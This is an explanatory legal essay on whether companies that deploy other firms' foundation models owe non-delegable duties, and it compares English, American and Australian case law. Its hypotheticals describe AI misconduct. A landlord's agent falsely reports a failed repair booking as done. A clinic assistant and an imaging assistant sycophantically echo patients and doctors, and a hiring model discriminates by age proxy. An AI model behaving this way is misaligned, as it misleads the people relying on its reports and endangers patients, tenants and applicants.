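# Non-delegable duties and companies that deploy other firms' foundation models

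## What a non-delegable duty is and who counts as a deployer

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty whose holder stays liable for its breach even after giving the work to an independent contractor. Despite the name, the holder is usually free to delegate the work. An independent contractor is a person or firm that runs its own business, is hired to produce a result, and controls how the work is done. Hospitals owe non-delegable duties to their patients, and employers owe them to their staff. English judges developed the doctrine in the nineteenth century, in disputes over reservoirs, party walls and dangers on the highway. It now matters to companies that use artificial intelligence, because most of them buy access to a model that another firm trained. When they use that model on patients, job applicants or customers, they may be liable for harm that originates in it.

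### Negligence and the ordinary contractor rule

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages, and negligence is the tort that covers most accidental harm. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* gives the usual elements of negligence: a duty of care owed to another person, a failure to meet the required standard, and foreseeable harm caused by that failure. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care for someone else's safety or interests, as a driver must for other road users. A driver who took reasonable care but still hit a cyclist is not liable in negligence, because the duty does not guarantee a good outcome.

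Since liability normally depends on the defendant's own fault, someone who hires a competent independent contractor is not ordinarily liable for the contractor's negligence. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a plumber who causes a traffic accident while hurrying to repair a leak. The homeowner who called the plumber is not liable for the accident. American judges give juries the same rule. The Ninth Circuit's *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model instruction for federal trials, defines the contractor as someone who performs services under an agreement while the customer has no right to control "the manner and means" of the work. That lack of control is also the usual justification for the rule. The Maryland Court of Special Appeals' *Jones v. Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission* (2019), an unreported and non-precedential opinion, quotes the standard account that the work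 is the contractor's own enterprise, so the contractor is the proper party to prevent the risk and spread its cost.

The rule can be hard on claimants. In the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants. Barclays had arranged the appointments and supplied the report form, but the court unanimously found for the bank because the doctor was in business on his own account, much like the bank's window cleaners or auditors. He had a portfolio of patients and clients, received a fee for each report, and could refuse any examination. A firm that sells the same AI model to thousands of customers is more clearly in business on its own account than the doctor was.

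### Two ways the hirer can still be liable

Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. The standard case is an employer who is liable for an employee's negligence. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated the English test in two stages. The relationship between defendant and wrongdoer must be employment or something akin to it, and the wrong must be closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do. A relationship with a true independent contractor fails the first stage. The court added that a defendant's greater ability to pay is no reason to extend the doctrine.

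A non-delegable duty can make a hirer liable for a contractor's negligence even when the hirer is not vicariously liable, as the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) shows. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Basildon. She alleged negligence by the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The council responsible for the school was not vicariously liable for them because they were supplied by a contractor, trading as Direct Swimming Services, and were not council employees. In the leading judgment, Lord Sumption considered whether the council had a duty only to be careful in what it did through its own staff, or a wider duty to see that whoever did the work took reasonable care. The court held that, on the facts alleged, the council had the wider duty. The case then went back to the High Court, which still had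 to decide whether anyone at the pool had been negligent.

In English law, a vicariously liable employer has committed no tort and pays for someone else's, whereas the holder of a non-delegable duty has broken its own duty, even though a contractor did the careless act. American courts often distinguish the two doctrines differently. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, lists the doctrine under vicarious responsibility and quotes case law that calls these duties "rules of vicarious liability". A Californian claimant must prove that the defendant hired the third party for the job the duty covers, that the third party's conduct broke that duty, that harm followed, and that the conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless.

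The label seldom matters to an injured pupil or patient, but it matters more when the thing that failed was software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the point in July 2026. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, dealt with harm that nobody caused on purpose. As Whittaker summarises its analysis, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so no one can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does. A hospital can still be vicariously liable for a doctor's carelessness in relying on the system's output.

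A non-delegable duty leaves more room for a claim. The taskforce's example is a National Health Service trust, the public body that runs a group of hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer because, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*, diagnosis is an integral part of the care that the trust took on. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks such a defendant is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. This view is far-reaching, but the taskforce's statement does not bind any court, and few AI cases have reached court so far. Applying *Woodland* is also difficult because that case concerned careless people, and a model can fail without anyone having been careless.

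How often the exception applies varies by country. Lord Sumption mainly wanted to stop the exception "from eating up the rule", and *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes such duties as rare in England. American judges have accepted exceptions more readily. The Maryland court counted some twenty exceptions to the contractor rule, including non-delegable duties, and quoted an earlier ruling that these exceptions have "practically subsumed the rule". Separate tests determine which relationships qualify.

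### Three meanings of "responsibility"

The claim that a company cannot outsource responsibility, common in writing about buying AI, is true, partly true or false depending on what the writer means.

Where the company owes a non-delegable duty, it must answer to the injured person, and the care it took over its purchase is no defence. In a 1937 case about mine safety that the UK Supreme Court relied on in *Woodland*, Lord Macmillan said that if the owner's duty "has not been performed", the owner is responsible however competent the agent selected to perform it. Where the company owes only an ordinary duty of care, the contractor rule applies, and the injured person may have to pursue the vendor.

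It may instead mean that the company must take care in choosing and supervising the vendor. Failing to do so is ordinary negligence by the company itself, and the company can be liable for it without any non-delegable duty. In *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), a farm hired a smaller farm to haul sugar beets and never asked how it screened drivers. The smaller farm's driver, who had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired, crossed the centre line and badly injured another trucker. The Minnesota Supreme Court recognised a claim for negligent selection of an independent contractor, as most states do, and stressed that the hirer in such a case is liable for its own negligence.

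The trucker still lost because the judges split evenly on whether the facts should go to a jury, which left the farm's earlier win in place. The trial judge had reasoned that the larger farm chose only the contractor, and that the contractor's choice of driver was "one step too far removed". An appeal judge disagreed, saying a jury could find that the farm should have known its contractor was careless about hiring. Buyers of AI are often in the farm's position. A clinic may choose a software company with some care but never ask how that company chose the model inside the product. Mandagere reports that the taskforce's list of possible failings by English professionals includes poor due diligence on a system, too little testing for the task, and failure to review the system's output.

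The third meaning concerns who bears the final cost, and here the slogan is mostly wrong because companies routinely shift that cost by contract. Lord Blackburn explained in 1881 that a person under a non-delegable duty may bargain for an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses, but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured". The duty holder compensates the injured person, then recovers from the contractor if it can. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes how a hospital could do this through an indemnity in the procurement contract or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party recover a share of the damages from another party liable for the same harm.

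Suppose a court awards a patient £500,000 against a trust, and the trust's contract caps what it can recover from the vendor at £100,000. The trust owes the patient the full sum, so it is left £400,000 out of pocket even if its purchasing was faultless. The same kind of shortfall can arise further up the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that a firm building an application may be unable to pass its own liability up to the company that supplied the underlying model.

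### The supply chain

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which many different products are built. The model developer is the company that trains it. An application vendor builds a product on the model, such as a triage assistant or a tool for sorting job applications, and sells it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own dealings with patients, applicants, customers or staff. "Vendor" alone means whoever sells to the deployer, either the model developer or the application vendor. The taskforce's map of the chain also includes the suppliers of data and hosting.

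One organisation can hold two of these roles. A hospital that buys a finished triage product is only a deployer. If its own engineers build the assistant on a model developer's service, the hospital is also the application developer and has no separate vendor. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another firm's foundation model. They count "scaffolding", the software that a firm builds around a model, as modification, but exclude firms that use a model unchanged. A hospital that deploys a model can owe its patients the same duty whether or not it counts as a downstream developer.

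Most deployers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets customers send inputs to a model and get outputs without holding the model. Customers can usually write standing instructions, adjust some settings, connect the model to their own records, and log inputs and outputs. They also get whatever documentation the developer publishes. They do not get the training data or the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that fix how the model behaves. Without the weights, they cannot examine the model from the inside or keep a copy. A developer may let customers stay on a named version for a time, but the developer decides when to withdraw that version and what replaces it. A deployer that buys through an application vendor may have even less control, and may not know which model it is using.

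Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that no one in this chain can see all of it, since the provider may know little about how customers will use a system and the deployer may know little about how people will engage with it. Williams and colleagues find a similar problem when firms modify models. Those firms may lack the access or information needed to find the risks in their own changes, and the original developer cannot predict every change its customers will make.

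### Alignment properties

Some faults in a purchased model are easy to notice, such as an outage or gibberish output. Failures in its alignment properties are harder to notice because they tend to produce fluent and plausible output. Alignment properties are the model's tendencies, such as honesty, staying within its authority or not flattering users, that determine whether it does what its deployer legitimately intends.

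A clinic might use an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. A patient writes that she feels much better and assumes she can stop her antibiotics halfway through the course. The assistant warmly agrees, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. The same model gives the correct advice when asked a neutral question about antibiotics, so a clinic that tests it only with neutral questions will miss the problem.

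Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants and has removed dates of birth from their files. The model gives lower scores to people who graduated long ago or list outdated software, both of which are proxies for age. Each ranking comes with a plausible reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants, and a rejected candidate sees only one decision.

The third case involves an agent, a model that uses other software to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A landlord's AI agent receives a complaint about a loose stair rail and tries to book a repair. The booking fails, but the agent marks the job as done. The landlord closes the complaint, and a week later a tenant falls. In California, a landlord's duty to keep a building reasonably safe is non-delegable. The Judicial Council of California quotes a ruling that the owner is liable for a contractor's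 negligence "no matter how carefully selected" the contractor was.

The clinic, the employer and the landlord each deal directly with the person harmed, and each is the obvious defendant, but none of them trained the model. According to Whittaker's summary, the taskforce considers a foundation model developer unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. That leaves much of the checking to the deployer, which sees only the model's inputs and outputs. This raises the questions of who must find faults before they hurt someone and whether a deployer can do so.

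## How to tell whether a tort duty can be handed over

Whether a company's duty is non-delegable depends mainly on the company's relationship with the injured person. English judges test that relationship against five features. American judges usually start from a list of established categories, and Australian judges apply a broader test of whether the company took responsibility for the injured person.

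### The English test

The UK Supreme Court decided *Woodland*, the swimming-lesson case, before any trial, after the lower courts had struck out the allegation of a non-delegable duty. According to the girl, her class went to the pool during school hours with a class teacher, for lessons that were part of the national curriculum.

Lord Sumption set aside an older line of cases about dangerous work, such as work that creates a hazard on a public road. He thought many of them relied on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards, and that courts might need to re-examine them. In the remaining cases he found five features:

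1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection. Prisoners and care-home residents are likely to qualify.
2. The claimant was already in the defendant's custody or care before the negligent act. From that relationship a court can infer a positive duty to protect the claimant, which goes further than the general duty not to cause harm.
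3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses someone else.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of its positive duty. While performing it, the contractor exercises the defendant's care of the claimant and the control that goes with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that function, and not in some side matter.

On the facts alleged, the case against the council had all five features. Swimming was part of the teaching the school had taken on, and the contractor's staff had charge of the girl while they taught her.

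The fourth feature rules out many claims, because a defendant that undertook only to arrange a service has not delegated a duty to perform it. Lord Sumption approved three earlier decisions on this point. A council was not liable for a taxi firm that drove children to school, because the council had to arrange and pay for transport but not provide it. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital it engaged to treat soldiers and their families. King's Healthcare NHS Trust was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the patient was not under its care. The laboratory case looks most like the purchase of an AI model, since the hospital sent material to a specialist firm and received a result. The case does not settle whether a hospital would be liable if it were treating the patient.

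Lord Sumption kept the category narrow because negligence law normally depends on fault. He did not treat the degree of risk as decisive, since ordinary negligence principles can already set a suitable standard of care for a risky activity. He also warned against imposing unreasonable costs on public services, but did not think this duty would do so. Until recently, schools had done most of the work through their own staff, for whom they were vicariously liable, so the duty largely replaced liability that outsourcing had removed. A patient could make the same argument against a hospital that replaced its triage nurses with a model.

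Lady Hale, who agreed with him, imagined three ten-year-olds hurt in similar swimming lessons. The first attends a fee-paying school and can sue for breach of contract. The second attends a state school that employs its own instructors, so the school is vicariously liable. The third attends a state school that uses a contractor, and she can sue her school only if it owes a non-delegable duty. Lady Hale thought that ordinary people would find it hard to see why the third girl should have no claim against her school. She also cautioned against reading the five features as if they were a statute, which leaves room to argue about facts the court did not have in mind.

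### The American categories

American tort law varies by state, but many courts draw on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the common law as numbered rules. The *Restatement of the Law Second, Torts* has a chapter on independent contractors in two parts. The first covers harm caused by the hirer's own fault, and the second covers the negligence of a contractor whom the hirer selected carefully. The table lists the main categories in the second part that could matter to deployers. Its AI examples are hypothetical, and each assumes that the vendor was careless.

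| Section | When the hirer is liable for the contractor's negligence | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 416 | The work creates an unreasonable risk of injury unless someone takes special precautions | A builder uses a vendor's system to steer a crane over a street |
| 422 | The hirer is a landowner with a duty to keep the property reasonably safe | A landlord's AI agent closes a complaint about a loose stair rail |
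| 423 | The hirer's activity threatens death or serious injury unless its equipment is carefully maintained | A bus company lets a model decide when brakes need repair |
| 424 | A statute or regulation requires the hirer to provide particular safeguards | A factory uses a model for a safety check that regulations require |
| 428 | A public authority imposed the duty as a condition of a franchise | An airline uses a model to plan fuel loads |
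| 429 | The injured person reasonably believed that the hirer or its staff were providing the service | A patient follows an assistant's advice, taking it to be the hospital's |

The Third Restatement replaces parts of the Second but keeps its structure. Under section 57, which Merjian quotes in *Housing Discrimination Is as Dangerous as Defective Stairs*, a hirer is not vicariously liable for physical harm caused by a contractor's wrongdoing except as sections 58 to 65 provide. Because the general rule and its exceptions concern physical harm, they apply more readily to a misdiagnosis than to a wrong price. Merjian also quotes a 1993 New York decision in which the court acknowledged that there are "no clearly defined criteria" for identifying non-delegable duties. A court can therefore recognise a new one on policy grounds.

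The California Supreme Court's *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) shows how judges weigh those grounds. Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she hit a stopped car. Three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have seen the fault. The court accepted that she had not been negligent but still held her liable, because the state's Vehicle Code required working brakes and her duty to maintain them was non-delegable.

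Chief Justice Traynor relied on both section 423 and section 424. He reasoned that the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with enough money to pay a claim, and can demand an indemnity. He also considered accident insurance a proper cost of driving. Most of this applies to a company that deploys a model, although a small clinic may be unable to demand an indemnity from a large developer.

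The California Supreme Court refused to go further and make drivers strictly liable, meaning liable even if nobody had been careless. It drew the line more exactly in *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), decided the same day. Another driver's brakes had failed after someone soldered a hydraulic line badly, but there was no evidence of who had done it or when. Because the driver had broken the Vehicle Code, he was presumed negligent unless he could prove that neither he nor the two businesses that had worked on the brakes had been careless. The court gave him another chance to show that he had not broken his duty, because the defect was there when he bought the car and no reasonable inspection would have found it. A deployer whose model arrived with a hidden fault would want to make the same argument.

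In the Alaska Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Power* (1987), the contractor was an emergency doctor employed by another company. The doctor examined a sixteen-year-old who had been airlifted to Fairbanks Memorial Hospital after falling from a cliff, but did not order procedures that could have revealed damage to the blood vessels serving the boy's kidneys. Nobody found the damage for nine or ten hours, and he lost both kidneys. The court assumed for the appeal that the doctor had been negligent.

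In *Jackson*, the judges first found that the hospital had a duty to provide emergency doctors, based on state regulations, the standards it had accepted to gain accreditation, and its own bylaws. They then held that this duty was too important to the community for the hospital to transfer. Their closest precedent concerned Alaska Airlines, which had contracted part of its scheduled service to a smaller carrier and was liable when the carrier's plane crashed. After *Jackson*, hospitals have reason to word their AI policies carefully, because a court could treat a promise to check every triage recommendation as evidence of a duty to do so.

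The ruling had limited effect, even within Alaska. In *Fletcher v. South Peninsula Hospital* (2003), the Alaska Supreme Court declined to apply it to a surgeon whom another doctor had recommended by referral, because the patient was relying on that surgeon, not on the hospital. The legislature had already narrowed it. Under the Alaska Statutes' *Civil liability of hospitals for certain physicians* (2019), a hospital is not liable for an emergency doctor's negligence if it gives notice that the doctor is an independent contractor and the doctor has the required insurance.

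In 1998 the Alaska Supreme Court described Alaska as the only state that imposed this duty for emergency care, although by 2003 it could cite similar decisions from South Carolina, Florida and New York. Courts in most other states rely on apparent agency, the idea behind section 429, under which a hospital is liable if it led the patient to believe that the doctor worked for it. A hospital can defeat such a claim by telling patients that the doctor is not its employee. The patient in *Fletcher* had signed a form saying that the doctors were not hospital employees. His apparent agency claim failed, even though he said that he was in extreme pain and had not read the form carefully.

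### The Australian test

Lord Sumption took much of his test from the High Court of Australia, whose version is wider. In *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984), a case about an injured worker, Justice Mason's test covered a defendant who had "undertaken the care, supervision or control" of another person or their property. It also covered a defendant whose position meant that it assumed a particular responsibility for their safety, where the person affected could reasonably expect due care. Ten years later the same court applied this reasoning to a fire that spread from one property to goods stored next door, so an Australian claimant need not be a child or a patient.

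Australian judges have also held defendants liable for people they could not direct. In 1982 the High Court found the national government liable for a child's injury at a school in the Australian Capital Territory, even though the state of New South Wales ran the school and employed its teachers. By the same reasoning, being unable to control how a vendor trains its model would not excuse a deployer.

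The High Court of Australia's latest ruling, *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), concerned a priest who sexually abused a child in 1969. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) report that five judges found the diocese liable and two dissented. To do so, the majority overruled part of a 2003 decision, *New South Wales v Lepore*, that had been an obstacle to claims for deliberate harm. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) explains that a delegate's intentional wrong can now breach a non-delegable duty if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the institution had assumed responsibility for the child's safety. The delegate does not have to be an employee.

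Lawyers disagree about how to describe the change. *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (Law and Religion Australia, 2026) presents it as an expansion of strict liability, while *Institutional Liability Expanded* (Saxton, Biviano and Galea, 2026) says that the change does not impose strict liability on duty holders. The disagreement is partly about wording. The claimant did not have to prove that the diocese itself was careless, but the diocese was liable only because the priest had done wrong.

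*AA* matters less for claims about faulty software, which cannot intend a crime, than for claims about crimes by the people behind it. A school might face such a claim if a vendor's employee used a tutoring product to groom a pupil. Even after *AA*, LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, advises claimants' solicitors that whether the duty exists still depends heavily on the facts.

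### Four deployers

A hospital that uses a triage model is the clearest case. Its patients are vulnerable, they are in its care, and they do not choose how it decides who needs treatment first. In England the hospital probably owes them a non-delegable duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the same view of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool. The hospital's best reply would be that the fourth feature is missing, because the vendor sold it a tool and never had charge of a patient. That reply is stronger if a nurse makes each decision with the model's advice, although the hospital would then be vicariously liable for any carelessness by the nurse. It is weaker if the model decides who waits, because the model is then doing part of the hospital's job.

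The hospital could not defend itself by saying it lacks the skill to build or inspect a model. In a 1942 case later endorsed in *Woodland*, Lord Greene rejected the argument that an institution is excused from an obligation it "could never perform" itself. The hospital would have a better defence against someone who had only used a symptom checker on its public website, because that person may not yet be in its care.

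In the United States, the answer depends on the state. An Alaskan patient could argue that triage is part of the emergency care covered by *Jackson*. The later statute might not help the hospital, because it protects against claims over insured physicians, not software. In a state that relies on apparent agency, a clear notice that an outside company runs the assistant might defeat the claim. That notice would probably matter little in England, where the duty arises because the hospital has accepted the patient.

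An employer probably also owes a non-delegable duty when it gives staff an AI safety assistant, because English law has long imposed such a duty on employers to provide a safe place of work, safe equipment and a safe system of working. Suppose a factory tells its maintenance workers to ask the assistant how to isolate a machine before repairing it. The assistant leaves out a step and a worker loses a finger. The assistant's instructions are part of the factory's system of work, so the worker has a strong case against the factory if the vendor was negligent.

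The claim would be weaker if the factory had a sound written procedure and a worker asked the assistant for a short cut, because the 1937 mine case excluded casual departures from a safe system from the employer's duty. In the United States, the California Supreme Court in *Maloney* listed employers' duties under the state's Labor Code as non-delegable. But workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme, replaces most negligence claims by employees against their employers.

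Whether a school with an AI tutor owes a non-delegable duty depends on how it uses the tutor. A pupil is as vulnerable as the girl in *Woodland*, and lessons are the school's central function. If the school leaves the tutor to direct an experiment in a compulsory chemistry lesson, it probably owes the duty, since a burned pupil could argue that the school had delegated both the teaching and the control that goes with it. If a teacher runs the lesson and the tutor only answers questions, the school probably does not owe the duty, since the teacher keeps control of the children and the vendor looks more like a textbook publisher. Lord Sumption said that schools are not liable for outsiders to whom they have delegated no control over a child, such as the staff of a museum.

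Optional use at home fits *Woodland* less well, because the duty covers only functions the school has undertaken to perform. A fee-paying school may owe more under its contract with parents. An Australian pupil could rely on the wider *Kondis* test. An American pupil would have to find a suitable statute or persuade a court that the duty was important enough to be non-delegable.

A shop with a customer chatbot probably owes no non-delegable duty for the chatbot's answers. Its customers are mostly adults who can leave the website or check the information elsewhere, and the shop does not have them in its care. American shops do owe a non-delegable duty to keep their premises reasonably safe for visitors, but wrong information about a refund is a different kind of harm from an injury on the premises. A shop that let a model schedule the cleaning of spills could face a claim under that duty if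 a visitor fell.

### Liability for the deployer's own carelessness

A shop can still be liable for its own negligence, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and relied on the airline's website chatbot for advice about bereavement fares. The advice was wrong, and Air Canada refused him a refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

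The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who relies on it. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline had made it negligently, and Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" and said it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity".

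In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline might have won if it had shown such care. The tribunal did not need to decide whether a contractor had been negligent, or whether Air Canada would have been liable for that negligence. *Moffatt* is therefore not a non-delegable duty case, though commentators sometimes cite it as proof that companies cannot outsource responsibility for AI. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. The decision is a small-claims ruling and does not bind other courts.

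Deployers can be careless in buying a system as well as in running it. In *Fletcher*, the patient lost his argument about non-delegable duty but won the right to a trial on whether the hospital had been negligent in renewing the surgeon's permission to practise there. The surgeon had disclosed an earlier suspension and had no malpractice insurance. When the patient's lawyers asked for its records, the hospital produced the surgeon's questionnaire but no evidence that it had investigated. A company that approved a model after reading only the vendor's answers to a questionnaire could be in a similar position.

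## Whether a faulty model counts as the vendor's negligence or as a defective tool

A hospital with a non-delegable duty is liable for its contractor's negligence. When a diagnostic model misses a tumour, however, the model cannot have been negligent in law, and its developers may have taken every reasonable precaution. English judges have also been less willing to impose liability on the innocent buyer of a defective tool than on someone who hires a negligent contractor. A patient's claim against the hospital can therefore depend on whether a purchased model is more like a tool or a contractor, and on whether anyone in the supply chain was at fault.

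### Two readings of the taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's January 2026 consultation draft covered only vicarious liability, and the law firm Mills & Reeve describes the discussion of non-delegable duties in July's final statement as entirely new. The statement is not binding, but judges will probably take it seriously. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and Whittaker notes that courts have often cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

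According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that a fault in a diagnostic tool could make a National Health Service trust liable even if the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. On a narrow reading, the trust is liable because its vendor was careless. That would be an ordinary use of *Woodland*, the swimming-lesson case, which Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise as liability for harm that results from the contractor's negligence. On a broad reading, the trust must pay for any defect that injures a patient, even if the vendor was also careful. Mishcon de Reya's summary is closer to the broad reading, since under it the duty holder is likely to be liable whenever an AI causes harm that the holder had a duty to prevent.

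The narrow reading fits the case law better. The council in *Woodland* had to ensure that whoever taught the girl took reasonable care, but it did not guarantee that the lesson would be safe. In the taskforce's example, the trust tries to blame the developer for the defect, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of a developer at fault. The broad reading would also have the odd result that a patient misdiagnosed by a contracted doctor would have to prove that somebody was careless, while a patient misdiagnosed by a model would not.

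Clyde & Co describe a clinical negligence claim that fails altogether. A clinician reasonably relies on an AI tool, the output is wrong, and the patient is harmed. Under the *Bolam* test, which English courts apply to clinicians, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. The defendant will argue that reasonable reliance on the tool passes this test and that nobody therefore breached a duty.

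Yet Clyde & Co also accept that a trust using AI owes a non-delegable duty and probably cannot escape it by pointing to a defective tool. Both views can be right, because they concern different claims. Reasonable reliance defeats a claim that the clinician was negligent, and so any claim that the trust is vicariously liable for the clinician, but it does not defeat a claim that the vendor was negligent in work the trust had undertaken to do. A patient who alleges only the clinician's negligence could therefore lose a case they would have won by also alleging the vendor's.

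### The employer who bought a bad tool

A House of Lords decision that favours buyers counts against even the narrow reading. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959), a maintenance fitter was knocking out a metal key with a hammer and a drift, a type of metal bar, when a splinter flew off the drift into his eye. The manufacturer had carelessly made the drift too hard, and the employer could have found the flaw only with tests that no employer would reasonably run. The fitter already had judgment against the manufacturer, and the Lords unanimously refused him judgment against his employer.

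The fitter had argued, in effect, that an employer is liable if anyone involved in providing a tool was negligent. As J. Anderson's case note *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment* recounts, Viscount Simonds objected that the chain of suppliers might begin with "the delving of the raw material of manufacture in a distant continent". He thought an employer should be liable only for the negligence of people to whom it had delegated its duty, and buying a tool on the market does not delegate that duty. The Lords indicated that they would have decided the same way if the employer had bought the drift directly from the manufacturer.

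A trust that buys access to a model could argue that, like the fitter's employer, it chose a reputable vendor and could not have seen the fault. It could add that the vendor relies on a model developer, which in turn relies on data suppliers the trust has never heard of. This defence might be weaker in California, where Chief Justice Traynor, in the 1968 brake case *Maloney*, treated insurance as a good reason to make the car's owner pay. Viscount Simonds, by contrast, refused to give any weight to the likelihood that the fitter's employer had insurance and the fitter did not.

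Anderson doubted that the Lords had drawn a sensible line. An employer who buys a drift from stock is not liable for the manufacturer's negligence, but may well be liable if the manufacturer has run out and makes the same drift specially for the order. Similarly, a hospital that uses a vendor's standard model would not be liable for the vendor's negligence, but one that pays for a version adapted to its own scanners might well be, although patients at both would run the same risk.

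Scottish judges had taken a harsher view of employers. Commercial Motor's *When English and Scots Disagree* reports that the Court of Session held employers personally responsible for safe equipment, so that they could not shift the blame to a supplier, however reputable. The Lords rejected that rule in *Davie*, but Parliament largely restored it for employees ten years later. Under the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*, a court must treat an employer as negligent if three things are true:

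- an employee suffers personal injury in the course of employment
- a defect in equipment that the employer provided for its business caused the injury
- the defect is wholly or partly the fault of a third party.

The employee does not have to identify the third party. That would help someone injured by an AI product, who may not know which of several companies made the mistake. The employer cannot contract out of the Act, but it can still pursue the supplier. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, breaches of the main health and safety regulations have not supported civil claims for accidents since October 2013, which leaves injured workers more dependent on the Act.

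A factory worker who lost a finger after following an AI safety assistant's advice would first have to persuade a court that software is "equipment". The Act lists plant, machinery, vehicles, aircraft and clothing as examples but doesn't fully define the term. Employers have disputed whether even physical objects qualify, including a door in *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* (2025). *Liability for Defective Ship* describes a claim over the *Derbyshire*, which broke in two off Japan in 1980 with the loss of everyone on board. Her owners argued that a ship could not be equipment, but the House of Lords held that it could.

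The Act does not cover patients, pupils or tenants, so *Davie* remains an obstacle for them. It also does not help a worker when nobody was at fault, because the defect must be a third party's fault.

### A tool or a contracted service

A model that a hospital reaches through an API resembles both a tool and a contractor's service. It is like a tool because the vendor sells the same model to many customers, nobody at the vendor examines the patient, and hospital staff decide when to use it and what to do with the answer. But the model stays on the vendor's computers, which process each scan as the hospital sends it, and the vendor can change the model between one patient and the next. The fitter's employer, by contrast, had the drift in its possession. A hospital that pays for each answer is in some ways more like one that pays an outside firm of radiologists to read its scans overnight.

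In *Davie*, Lord Reid suggested a more useful test than the form of the purchase. He thought an employer was liable for an independent contractor who carried out the employer's personal duty and did work that its own staff might normally do. Hospitals do not normally build scanners, but their staff do read scans and decide which patients need treatment first. The vendor looks like a contractor if the hospital uses the model to select which scans no radiologist needs to see, and like a toolmaker if the model only highlights shadows for a radiologist who reads every scan.

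Lord Reid was confident of the employer's liability only where a reasonable inspection would have revealed the contractor's bad work, a qualification that could help a hospital. A hospital testing a model through an API may find some faults, but others will not show up in any test it could reasonably run.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts look at how a person and a system worked together rather than how engineers built the system. If the person controls each step, Yao treats the system as a pure tool and applies the law on defective products and inadequate warnings. If the person and the system plan together, as when a doctor acts on a system's diagnosis, Yao uses the rules on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. If the system deviates on its own, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the employer's business for a private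 errand, and adds strict product liability.

A single task can move between these categories, so Yao would have courts rely on the log of the interaction. Under this approach, a hospital's contract would not settle whether its model was a tool, because the answer could change with how staff used it each time. But Yao is mainly concerned with dividing responsibility between users and developers. A patient is neither and took no part in the interaction, so it should matter little to her whether the doctor or the model led it.

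### One misdiagnosis in three versions

Suppose a woman arrives at an NHS emergency department with chest pain. A doctor requests a scan and notes that she has probably strained a muscle. The trust's imaging assistant, which a vendor built on another company's foundation model, processes the scan and the note together and reports no clot in her lungs. A radiologist reading the scan afresh would have seen one, but the radiologist on duty gives the scan only the quick check that many hospitals use for scans marked clear. The woman goes home, and two days later she collapses and suffers permanent heart damage. Investigators find that the assistant's reports tend to match whatever the referring doctor has suggested, a form of sycophancy.

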